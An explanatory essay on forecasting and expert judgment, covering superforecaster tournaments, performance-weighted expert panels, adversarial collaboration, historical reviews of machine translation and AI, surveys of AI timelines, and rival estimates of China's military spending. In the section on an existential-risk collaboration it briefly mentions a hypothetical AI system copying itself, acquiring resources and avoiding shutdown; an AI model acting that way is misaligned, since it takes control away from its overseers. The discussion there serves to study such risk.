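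The project's researchers analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 events over the first two years. They had randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so they could measure what helped. A training course of about an hour improved scores by roughly a tenth. It taught people to start with the base rate (how often similar events happen) and to average different estimates. Working in teams also helped, although discussion among like-minded people often makes them more extreme. These teams had reason to resist that tendency because they knew every forecast would be scored.

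At the end of each year the project selected roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if their success had been luck. This is good evidence that forecasting skill exists and that past scores can identify it. It is less clear how much of their later success came from skill, because they also gained better teammates and a title to live up to.

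This method of selection needs many questions. If each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, a skilled forecaster who says 70% every time will have a Brier score 0.04 better, on average, than an ignorant one who says 50%. But luck on individual questions is so large that it takes about 84 questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. Analysts of secret weapons programmes seldom get that many answers. Officials could choose such analysts by their scores on other subjects, but would then have to assume that the skill carries over.

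The most repeated claim about the tournament, that its best forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports, comes from a 2013 newspaper column. The underlying comparison was between two sets of group forecasts rather than individuals. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, in which employees traded on the outcome of the same kind of question. The project's forecasts came from its best statistical method for combining predictions, which gave more weight to people with good records and made the average more extreme. Critics have argued that this method explains much of the gap, and that the volunteers' own prediction market had no clear advantage over the analysts' market.

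Researchers also dispute whether the agencies' prediction market was more accurate than their ordinary written reports. A 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner concluded that it was. The dispute is harder to settle because the reports contained few explicit probabilities. Readers had to infer them from the text, so a bad score could have come from the report or from the reader. Mandel (2019) urged scepticism because the study's methods had limitations and it left out some of its results. He did not object to scoring itself, and had previously recommended that the agencies monitor their accuracy openly and look closely at ways of combining forecasts.

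### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke developed a method for testing experts who have no long track record. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer perhaps ten or more questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a median, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

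If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low figures, 45% between her low figures and her medians, 45% between her medians and her high figures, and 5% above her high figures. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as far as she did. If ten true answers fall into these four groups as 1, 4, 5 and 0, in that order, her score is about 0.68. If a colleague's ranges are too narrow and his counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3, his score is about 0.014.

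An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness, or how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a broad reference range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 83% |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 17% |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.5% |

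Expert C gives the most precise answers but has almost no influence. One expert's calibration score can be hundreds of times another's, while informativeness seldom differs more than a few-fold, so precise answers cannot make up for poor calibration. In many applications the organiser also excludes anyone below a minimum calibration score. Most experts in published applications score below 0.05, which suggests that ranges as overconfident as the colleague's above are common.

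The method can reduce a panel almost to one person. With the weights in the table, the three experts' combined estimate would be only as precise as the average of 1.4 equally weighted experts, even if their errors were independent and equally variable. Relying so heavily on one expert is justified if the test has identified the best judge, but not if she was lucky on ten questions.

To find out, researchers have calculated the weights from some of the test questions and checked the combined forecast against the rest. Early checks gave mixed results, and in 2008 Robert Clemen found that performance weights had no clear advantage over simple averaging. In a later analysis by Abigail Colson and Cooke, the weights did better than simple averaging in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke has an interest in the outcome, but the test is fair because the weights did not depend on the answers used to judge them.

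All of these checks used test questions to predict performance on other test questions, so they cannot show that the weights work for the question the government cares about, which may concern a distant date or a hidden programme. For example, someone who tested the American services on the number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 would have given the Air Force almost no weight, because its estimates had been the furthest from the truth. But in 1964 the Air Force's forecast for 1970 was closer than the agencies' main forecast, although still much too low. The earlier questions tested whether analysts exaggerated a force that barely existed, while the later one tested whether they could foresee a huge construction programme.

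An organiser can also stack a panel by choosing the test questions. An organiser who wants a high estimate can ask about cases in which rivals surprised everyone with a new weapon, since alarmed experts will do well on them, and the resulting weights will look objective. Organisers could guard against this by letting experts from each side of the dispute propose half the questions before anyone sees the answers.

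### Agreeing on the test in advance

Adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted as an alternative to exchanges of hostile articles, takes that idea further. Two people who disagree design a study together. To avoid deciding what the evidence means only after seeing whom it helps, they write down beforehand what each expects the study to find and which results would count against them. A neutral third person often collects the data or settles disputes.

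In the earlier example of a secret missile, the alarmed experts began at 80% and the doubtful ones at 20%, and they could disagree about how to read blank photographs. They might still agree that a missile programme would have to test its engines in flight, and that listening stations would have an 80% chance of detecting such tests within two years. Suppose they also agree that the stations would detect nothing if there were no programme, so that a detection would settle the dispute. If the stations detect nothing in two years, the odds on both sides fall to a fifth of what they were, taking the alarmed experts from 80% to 44% and the doubtful ones from 20% to 5%. The gap between them narrows from 60 percentage points to about 40, and none of them can claim to have expected this result all along.

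Team B and the agencies could have done this with the Backfire bomber, whose use against the United States depended on tankers. In 1976, each could have recorded how many Soviet tankers and refuelling exercises it expected by 1980. This would have taken far less time than arguing about the bomber's range, and by 1980 officials would have known which team had better understood the bomber's purpose.

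Scientists have had mixed success with the method. In 2023 Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, who had published conflicting findings on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income, reanalysed the data together with Mellers as mediator. They agreed that happiness levels off only for the unhappiest people. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on a set of predictions and had independent laboratories test them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some of each theory's predictions, but neither side gave up its theory. Later researchers can still use the public record of what each side predicted.

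No one appears to have run a controlled trial of whether adversarial collaboration makes intelligence estimates more accurate. The method also requires opponents who are willing to write down predictions that may prove wrong, and they may choose only tests they expect to pass. A commissioner can reduce this problem by asking each side to propose the tests the other must answer. If the two sides cannot find any observation they would predict differently, collecting more evidence is unlikely to settle their dispute.

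## Expert forecasts of AI progress and who was asked

In 1966 an American committee advised its government that computers would not translate Russian usefully any time soon. Seven years later a British mathematician told the British government that general-purpose AI was as remote as ever. Both reviews set back research in the fields they examined by a decade or more. Researchers now put such questions to hundreds or thousands of people at once, but the answers still depend on whom they invite and how they word the question.

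### The committee on machine translation

In October 1963, after funding machine translation research for about ten years, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation requested an expert committee, known as ALPAC. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had sat on the panel that dismissed the alarm over Soviet cybernetics. *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996), a short history of the committee, describes the other members. David Hays and Anthony Oettinger had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. Alan Perlis studied AI, John Carroll was a psychologist, and Charles Hockett and Eric Hamp were linguists. Hamp joined after Hockett resigned. No member still worked on machine translation, but the committee heard evidence from several people who did.

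Hays and Oettinger knew from experience why the work was hard. But people who leave a field in disappointment are a pessimistic sample of those who have worked in it. A committee of active researchers would have leaned toward optimism, since the people who stay in a field are the more hopeful ones, and would also have had an interest in the funding.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said that the government could support machine translation research either for its intellectual interest or because it promised early practical benefits. The committee applied the practical standard because agencies had funded most of the work for practical reasons. It found that the government had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Even a machine that worked would therefore have had trouble justifying its cost on practical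 grounds.

The members counted as machine translation only useful text that no human had translated or edited. They knew of no machine that had produced such text from general scientific writing, and wrote that "none is in immediate prospect". Their evidence was good. In one study, readers of raw machine translations in physics scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations, and readers of edited machine translations scored 13% lower. One system had translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Edited machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside contractors.

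The committee also printed samples from four recent systems alongside clearer sentences from a 1954 demonstration. Hutchins thinks this comparison was unfair, because engineers had built the 1954 system for a restricted set of sentences, while two of the four later systems were still prototypes. Titus (1967) objected that the newest Air Force material in the report dated from November 1964, two years before publication. Still, Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that machine translation was useless without editing and probably uneconomical with it.

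Yngve was nonetheless convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though he called the date "anybody's guess". The committee quoted him, and its own forecast was consistent with his. Its members thought it very unlikely that machine translation would arrive "suddenly or at least quickly", but gave no date or probability. According to Hutchins, the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless. Pierce had to add a statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for research on computers and language, because of fears that the report would end that work too.

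Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, only partly because of the committee. Nelson (1967) reported that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years, so their doubts began before the committee first met.

The committee was right about the near term. The Air Force adopted Systran, a descendant of one of the four sampled systems, in 1970, but computers did not translate general text fluently until neural networks replaced earlier methods in the 2010s. Hutchins faults the members for considering only what the American government needed to read in Russian and overlooking the needs of international business. Research continued in Europe and Japan while America fell behind.

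### One man's review of AI

In September 1971 the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill for a "considered appreciation" of AI, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, a catalogue of his papers. Lighthill was a mathematician known for his work on fluids, and the council chose him because he was outside the field. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* later defended the choice on the grounds that it followed normal British practice and that his varied background made him an "inside-outsider". Lighthill spent two months on the review and named 51 people whose work or advice he had used. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) presents the review with four replies.

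An outsider has less at stake than a researcher in the field but still has existing views. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Anyone who knew this could have guessed what he would think of research into general intelligence. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill some initial direction. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's archivist, writes in the article *Brain boxes* that the council was worried about the cost of the American computers that researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex wanted.

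Lighthill approved of two kinds of AI research, machines for particular practical jobs and computer models of the brain and mind. He called the work between them "building robots", which covered any system that imitated human abilities, such as using language or solving puzzles, without doing a useful job. Researchers hoped this work would connect the other two, but he thought it had failed. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. With 30 choices at each step, there are about 590 trillion ways to take ten steps.

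This classification made it hard for the middle category to succeed. Terry Winograd, a young American researcher, had written a program that could converse about toy blocks on a table. Lighthill praised it highly but credited it mainly to the study of human language, which he had put in a category he approved of. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the middle category was basic research with its own aim, to discover the general principles of intelligent behaviour. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy observed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers.

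The specialists disagreed. At Edinburgh, Donald Michie defended the field and asked for better computers, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, sided with Lighthill. Their department was also quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers, so a review by Edinburgh's own experts would have depended heavily on which of them the council asked.

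Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and refused to speculate about anything after 2000. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000. That was correct, and the scientists who had written to him about machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000 were wrong. He was less accurate about particular skills. He wrote that the recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read cheques. The best chess programs of 1972 played like good amateurs, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. It won largely by combining fast search with a human-designed method of evaluating positions, the combination Lighthill had described.

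Basic AI research in Britain quickly lost its funding, and no comparable effort began until the 1980s. Lighthill's forecast did not require these cuts, because research that will not pay off within 25 years may still be worth doing. His review also did not independently confirm the American report of 1966, because he relied on that report for machine translation, adding that nothing since had undermined its conclusion.

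### Asking the whole field

A survey can dilute any single expert's influence, but someone still has to choose whom to invite, and the people who accept may differ from those who don't. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups, each separately, when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

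| Group | Replies | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |

Attendees of a conference on human-level AI were six times as likely to reply as the Greek researchers, and they gave the earliest median date, 2040. They made up 42% of the combined sample, whose median was also 2040. The groups' dates differed by at most ten years, though, which is much less than the uncertainty most respondents expressed.

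AI Impacts, a Californian research group, has since surveyed people who published at leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they had shown any interest in human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those it reached. The group kept almost all the questions from 2016 and 2022 so the results can be compared, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date was 2060 in the previous survey and is 2042 in the latest, published in September 2026.

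Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to move a forecast date earlier, they should already have done so. Two large revisions in the same direction are therefore a mild sign that AI researchers have been slow to react to progress in their own field, though a run of surprising advances could produce the same pattern.

With a 15% response rate, the results could be heavily biased. If half of those who reply expect such machines before 2047, the proportion of all invited researchers who do could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The organisers compared response rates across different groups of researchers and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. This makes bias from the traits they could look up less likely, but it doesn't show whether the people who never answered held different opinions.

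A change of wording had a much larger effect than any bias they found. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should not be later. But the combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind.

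A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had 475 respondents, mostly academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The question did not mention dates, though readers can easily mistake the result for a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher who expected a new training method to produce AGI by 2030 would have agreed with the majority. The answers are also hard to score, because developers continually change their methods and the survey did not define when an approach would stop being current.

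### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members answer new questions about once a month, many with deadlines near enough for the answers to be scored. The institute announced the panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

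The 277 experts who replied to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Only 43% came from computer science or industry. That mix is sensible for questions about how AI will affect the economy, but less obviously so for predicting what the next model will be able to do.

Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, as part of the funder's work on potential risks from advanced AI. A funder with that concern might prefer experts who expect rapid progress. If the organisers had recruited such people mainly from one profession, that profession's forecasts should stand out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, found no systematic differences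 between the four professions. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The organisers could still have chosen people with similar views from all four professions.

The panel's organisers have also misdescribed one of their own results. They presented experts with several scenarios for AI in 2030 and first reported a 23% chance of the "rapid" one. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the launch announcement, objected that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert could answer 23% because she is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, or because she sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report.

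### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the same institute held a tournament on risks to human survival with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who tried for months to persuade one another. On four questions about AI progress that have since been resolved, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both did in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts in the field at 8.6%.

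The specialists were less wrong but still badly surprised. The four questions also provide less evidence than four independent ones would, because all of them depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The participants had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate every technology.

The selection of experts may even have improved their forecasts. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI. A sceptic could reasonably have called the expert group stacked in 2022. Its forecasts on these questions leaned in the right direction, but that does not show that its much more speculative forecasts about human extinction are accurate.

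The standing panel seems to be repeating the error. Its median expert expected AI to reach 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026, and a model has since scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. That score does not settle the forecast, which covers the whole benchmark, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

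Another forecast was that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, created this measure by recording how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*, so a model with an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours would have a 50% horizon of 13.6 hours. These are the hours a skilled person would need, and the model might finish the same task in minutes.

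A model had nearly reached the forecast 3.4 hours by May, with seven months left. The forecast therefore looks too low, but the error may turn out to be small when measured in time. If horizons double every four months, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only four months.

### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and then speeds up its own development, leading to superintelligence by the end of that year. In early 2026 the authors compared their predictions with events and estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. For example, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test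 of fixing bugs in real software, but the best score at that point was about 75%.

The scenario put the superhuman programmer 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the same progress would take about 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until November 2027. This calculation assumes a constant pace, whereas the scenario depends on AI making research faster and faster. An early shortfall could therefore delay the later stages by much more, or a late acceleration could make up for it.

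The authors graded themselves, but they had published enough numbers for critics to repeat the grading. The grade is also an imperfect measure of their forecasts, because the scenario detailed a plausible course of events and not all its dates were their median forecasts. Several of them thought in 2025 that the superhuman programmer would probably arrive later than the scenario showed. They overestimated the speed of progress by a third to a half, while the institute's median expert apparently underestimated it, so neither group's record justifies dismissing the other.

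A 2025 METR trial found that programmers also overestimated AI tools already in use. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 39%). After finishing, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by about 20%.

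METR also asked outsiders for predictions. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, so the people with the least experience of the work were furthest from the truth. All three groups were wrong in the same direction, so a panel drawn from all of them would have been wrong too. They may all have relied on the same impressive demonstrations. The programmers' belief afterwards is more worrying, because it means that people can use a system for months and still misjudge its effect unless someone times them.

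The result applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they knew well, and METR's follow-up suggests that it soon went out of date. In results published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but the uncertainty range for both estimates included no saving. METR distrusted these figures because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI helped those people and tasks most, the trial understated the benefit. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

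### Different people or different questions

Forecast dates for human-level AI from surveys, superforecasters and AI companies can differ by decades. Evidence from AI Impacts suggests that definitions explain much of the difference. AI Impacts randomly assigned two wordings of the question within one group of researchers, so the 69-year gap between the answers cannot come from who was asked.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked, and the differences that matter are not always ones an organiser would think to balance. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America, answering the same question, expected it to take 74. But the difference between professions on the standing panel was too small to detect. A panel with equal numbers of economists and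 computer scientists could therefore look balanced even though its forecast depended on where its members had studied.

AI companies' forecasts are the hardest to interpret. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the White House that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That is about 15 years before the date in the latest AI Impacts survey, but the two forecasts are compatible because the survey asked when machines would be able to do every task, including physical work such as plumbing, more cheaply than people.

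Laboratory staff also see new models months before anyone else, which should help them predict next year's test scores but is less useful for predicting the 2040s. They benefit if investors expect rapid progress, and people who expect it are more likely to apply to work there. Nobody has assigned computer scientists to AI companies the way researchers assigned forensic experts to the prosecution or the defence, so a gap between their forecasts and other people's could reflect any mixture of knowledge, self-interest and selection.

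### What opponents learned from each other

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration among 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, by 2100. The median probability was 20% in the concerned group, who were all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

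Neither group moved much towards the other. They agreed on some observations that would matter, such as whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But based on the groups' predictions of how they would react, even one of the best of these observations would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

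The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and counted outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how quickly AI would become powerful enough to do such harm, and how extreme the harm would be. Many sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that people would respond to warning signs, while the concerned group gave more weight to the possibility that AI systems would soon surpass people and pursue aims of their own.

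The organisers had selected people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are in general. The design also cannot separate opinion from profession, because nearly all the superforecasters were on one side and all the concerned participants were specialists. A second group of sceptical AI researchers and worried superforecasters could have shown whether participants were defending a view of AI or a way of forecasting.

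## Estimates of China's military spending and AI systems

China announces a military budget each year, but few people outside the country think the figure is complete. Outside estimates of actual spending range from about a third above the official figure to three times that figure. Americans also disagree about how far Chinese AI systems trail their own, a gap researchers usually measure in months. In both disputes, specialists can reach different estimates from much the same evidence because they convert or weight it differently.

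### The main estimates

China's official military budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion), according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2025 budget was about $246.5 billion, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China actually spent $336 billion that year. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) puts the total at $341 billion. The US Defense Department thinks real spending may be 32 to 63% above the official budget.

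The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, estimated a much larger figure of up to $711 billion for 2022. Eaglen explains her calculation in *China's Hidden Military Spending*. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) criticised estimates of that size in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* and estimated $471 billion for 2024.

The estimates cover different years, so the table also shows the ratio of each one to the official budget for the same year. The last column compares China's spending with each source's own figure for American spending.

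| Source | Year | Estimate | Multiple of official budget | China as a share of US spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2025 | $246.5bn | 1.0 | |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $336bn | 1.4 | 35% |
| IISS | 2025 | $341bn | 1.4 | |
| US Defense Department | 2025 report | 32–63% above official | 1.3–1.6 | |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471bn | 2.0 | 36–38% |
| Eaglen (AEI) | 2022 | $711bn | 3.1 | 96% |

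SIPRI converts yuan into dollars at market exchange rates, so its figure exceeds the official one only because it includes more items. The official budget excludes the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force for internal security), some military research, parts of the space programme and the running costs of provincial bases. It also includes some items that other countries fund from other budgets, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers.

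The Defense Department's estimates of China's military spending have fallen relative to China's official budget. In 2002 the department reported that spending might be four times the official budget or more. More recently it put 2024 spending at 40 to 90% above the official figure, or $330 to $450 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*. CSIS suggests that Beijing's figures may have become more accurate since 2002, though the department's estimate that year may also have been too high. The lower estimates are more credible because the department asks Congress for money partly to counter China, and so has little to gain from reducing them.

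### From $229 billion to $711 billion

Eaglen works on defence budgets and wants the United States to spend more on its forces. In 2023 Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator, cited American intelligence in saying that Chinese military spending was probably close to $700 billion. The intelligence agencies did not publish a breakdown. Business Insider describes Eaglen's report as an attempt to show how they might have reached that number.

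She began with the official budget for 2022, $229 billion, and divided it between personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment in the proportions China had reported to the United Nations for 2020. Then she adjusted each part for lower prices in China. A purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. If a shirt costs 42 yuan in China and $10 in America, the PPP rate for shirts is 4.2 yuan to the dollar, even if the market exchange rate is 6.8.

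| Billions of dollars, 2022 | Personnel | Training and maintenance | Equipment | Omitted items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 68 | 76 | 85 | | 229 |
| After converting prices | 68 | 121 | 135 | | 324 |
| After adjusting wages | 293 | 121 | 135 | | 549 |
| After adding omitted items | 293 | 121 | 135 | 162 | 711 |

The omitted items include about $45 billion for the People's Armed Police, $46 billion for research, $21 billion for space and $2 billion for the coast guard. The other $48 billion covers retirement and demobilisation payments, construction in the South China Sea and imported arms. Eaglen thinks even $711 billion may be too low, because no public figures exist for China's maritime militia or its state-sponsored hackers.

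Secrecy accounts for only a third of the $482 billion that she adds to the official budget. The wage adjustment accounts for almost half, and the price conversion for the remaining fifth. Most of the increase would remain even if Beijing published a complete budget.

Eaglen notes that her total is consistent with the intelligence estimate of $700 billion, but that is weak confirmation if she set out to reconstruct the estimate. *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reaches a similar multiple, raising the figure for China's 2017 spending from $154.4 billion to $467.4 billion. But it uses the same kinds of adjustment, so any fault in the method would affect both estimates. Beaver mainly recommended that the government publish its analysis, which would at least let outsiders check the $700 billion. The AEI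 report is more cautious than many who quote it. cdrsalamander's blog post praising the report, *Keeping an Eye on the Long Game*, reproduces its warning that it offers "only a rough estimate".

### The case against the high figure

Taylor Fravel and Eric Heginbotham study Asian security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where George Gilboy, an energy executive, is a research affiliate. The three worry that inflated estimates will lead Washington to overreact. They accept that China spends far more than it admits and that a yuan buys more than the market exchange rate implies, but they object to how the analysts with the highest estimates correct for these two facts.

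On wages, Fravel and colleagues mainly criticise a 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson, which valued military labour at 1.2 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, Chinese soldiers' pay converts to more than five times as many dollars as at the market rate. Fravel and colleagues looked up actual pay instead. An American army sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month, and a Chinese one about $1,014 at the market rate, a ratio of 2.7. Eaglen's personnel figure implies a ratio of 4.3. In a later article for War on the Rocks, the three critics again objected that inferring military wages indirectly gives results that don't match the pay data.

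They also question whether a Chinese soldier is equivalent to an American one. PPP rates are meant to compare equivalent goods, and a two-year conscript has less training and experience than a long-serving professional. Valuing both at an American wage counts China's cheap labour as a military advantage, although America pays more partly to attract and keep better soldiers.

Fravel and colleagues point out that Eaglen and others convert China's equipment spending at an exchange rate for the whole economy, which includes food, haircuts and rent. The World Bank's 2017 survey put that rate at 4.2 yuan to the dollar, when the market rate was 6.8. The bank's rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3, which means these goods cost more in China than the market rate suggests. Fravel and colleagues attribute this to imported components, trade barriers and the cost of developing substitutes for foreign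 technology. Converting China's equipment budget at the machinery and equipment rate gives a smaller dollar figure.

Applying these two changes to Eaglen's own table lowers her total to roughly $530 billion, with every item on her list of omissions still included. Her personnel figure falls from $293 billion to about $184 billion if the ratio for wages is 2.7, and her equipment figure falls from $135 billion to about $62 billion at the World Bank's equipment rate.

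The change to wages rests on stronger evidence than the change to equipment. The World Bank's machinery rate covers the whole economy, and a navy buying from China's enormous shipyards may pay much less for a hull than that rate implies. If equipment stays at the market exchange rate, as a compromise, the total is about $550 billion. So the wage adjustment still matters most, and actual pay scales support its critics.

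They also object to the American total. Eaglen included China's coast guard and some retirement payments in China's total, but compared it with the Pentagon's appropriated budget of $742 billion. The United States pays for its coast guard and most veterans' benefits through other departments. In 2024, including them would have raised American spending from $846 billion to $1,229 billion. An earlier study, the Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget in Context*, was even more lopsided. According to Fravel and colleagues, it removed research from the American budget and compared the rest with a Chinese total that included extra research.

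Counting the same items for both countries affects the comparison more than the choice of price conversion does. Fravel and colleagues' estimate of Chinese spending is 40% higher than SIPRI's, but they also count more American spending, so both find that China spends a little over a third as much as the United States.

The critics also argue that a country spending nearly $700 billion a year should have more modern fighters, nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers and naval tonnage than China does. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Eaglen estimates that most of the adjusted official budget went on people, so a shortage of submarines doesn't contradict her total. America also built its fleet over decades of high spending, and a rival could match its annual purchases for years and still have a smaller fleet.

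Fravel and colleagues concede that their $471 billion estimate is one point in a plausible range, and they have put their calculations online. After they published, the World Bank released newer price data, which raised the estimate only to $474 billion. Fravel and colleagues leave out nuclear weapons, intelligence and non-military space programmes for both countries.

### Buying weapons

A later dispute concerns only spending on military equipment. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on it in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The group's founder, Jackie Deal, has worked under contract for the Pentagon and testified to Congress about Chinese forces.

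China told the United Nations that 42.4% of its 2024 military spending went on equipment. That share of the year's official budget is about $98 billion at the market exchange rate, or about $76 billion at the World Bank's rate for machinery. Both are well below the $152 billion that the consultancy's figures imply for the Pentagon. China's 4% lead therefore depends on hidden purchases, a favourable price conversion or both, and it is far smaller than the uncertainty about either.

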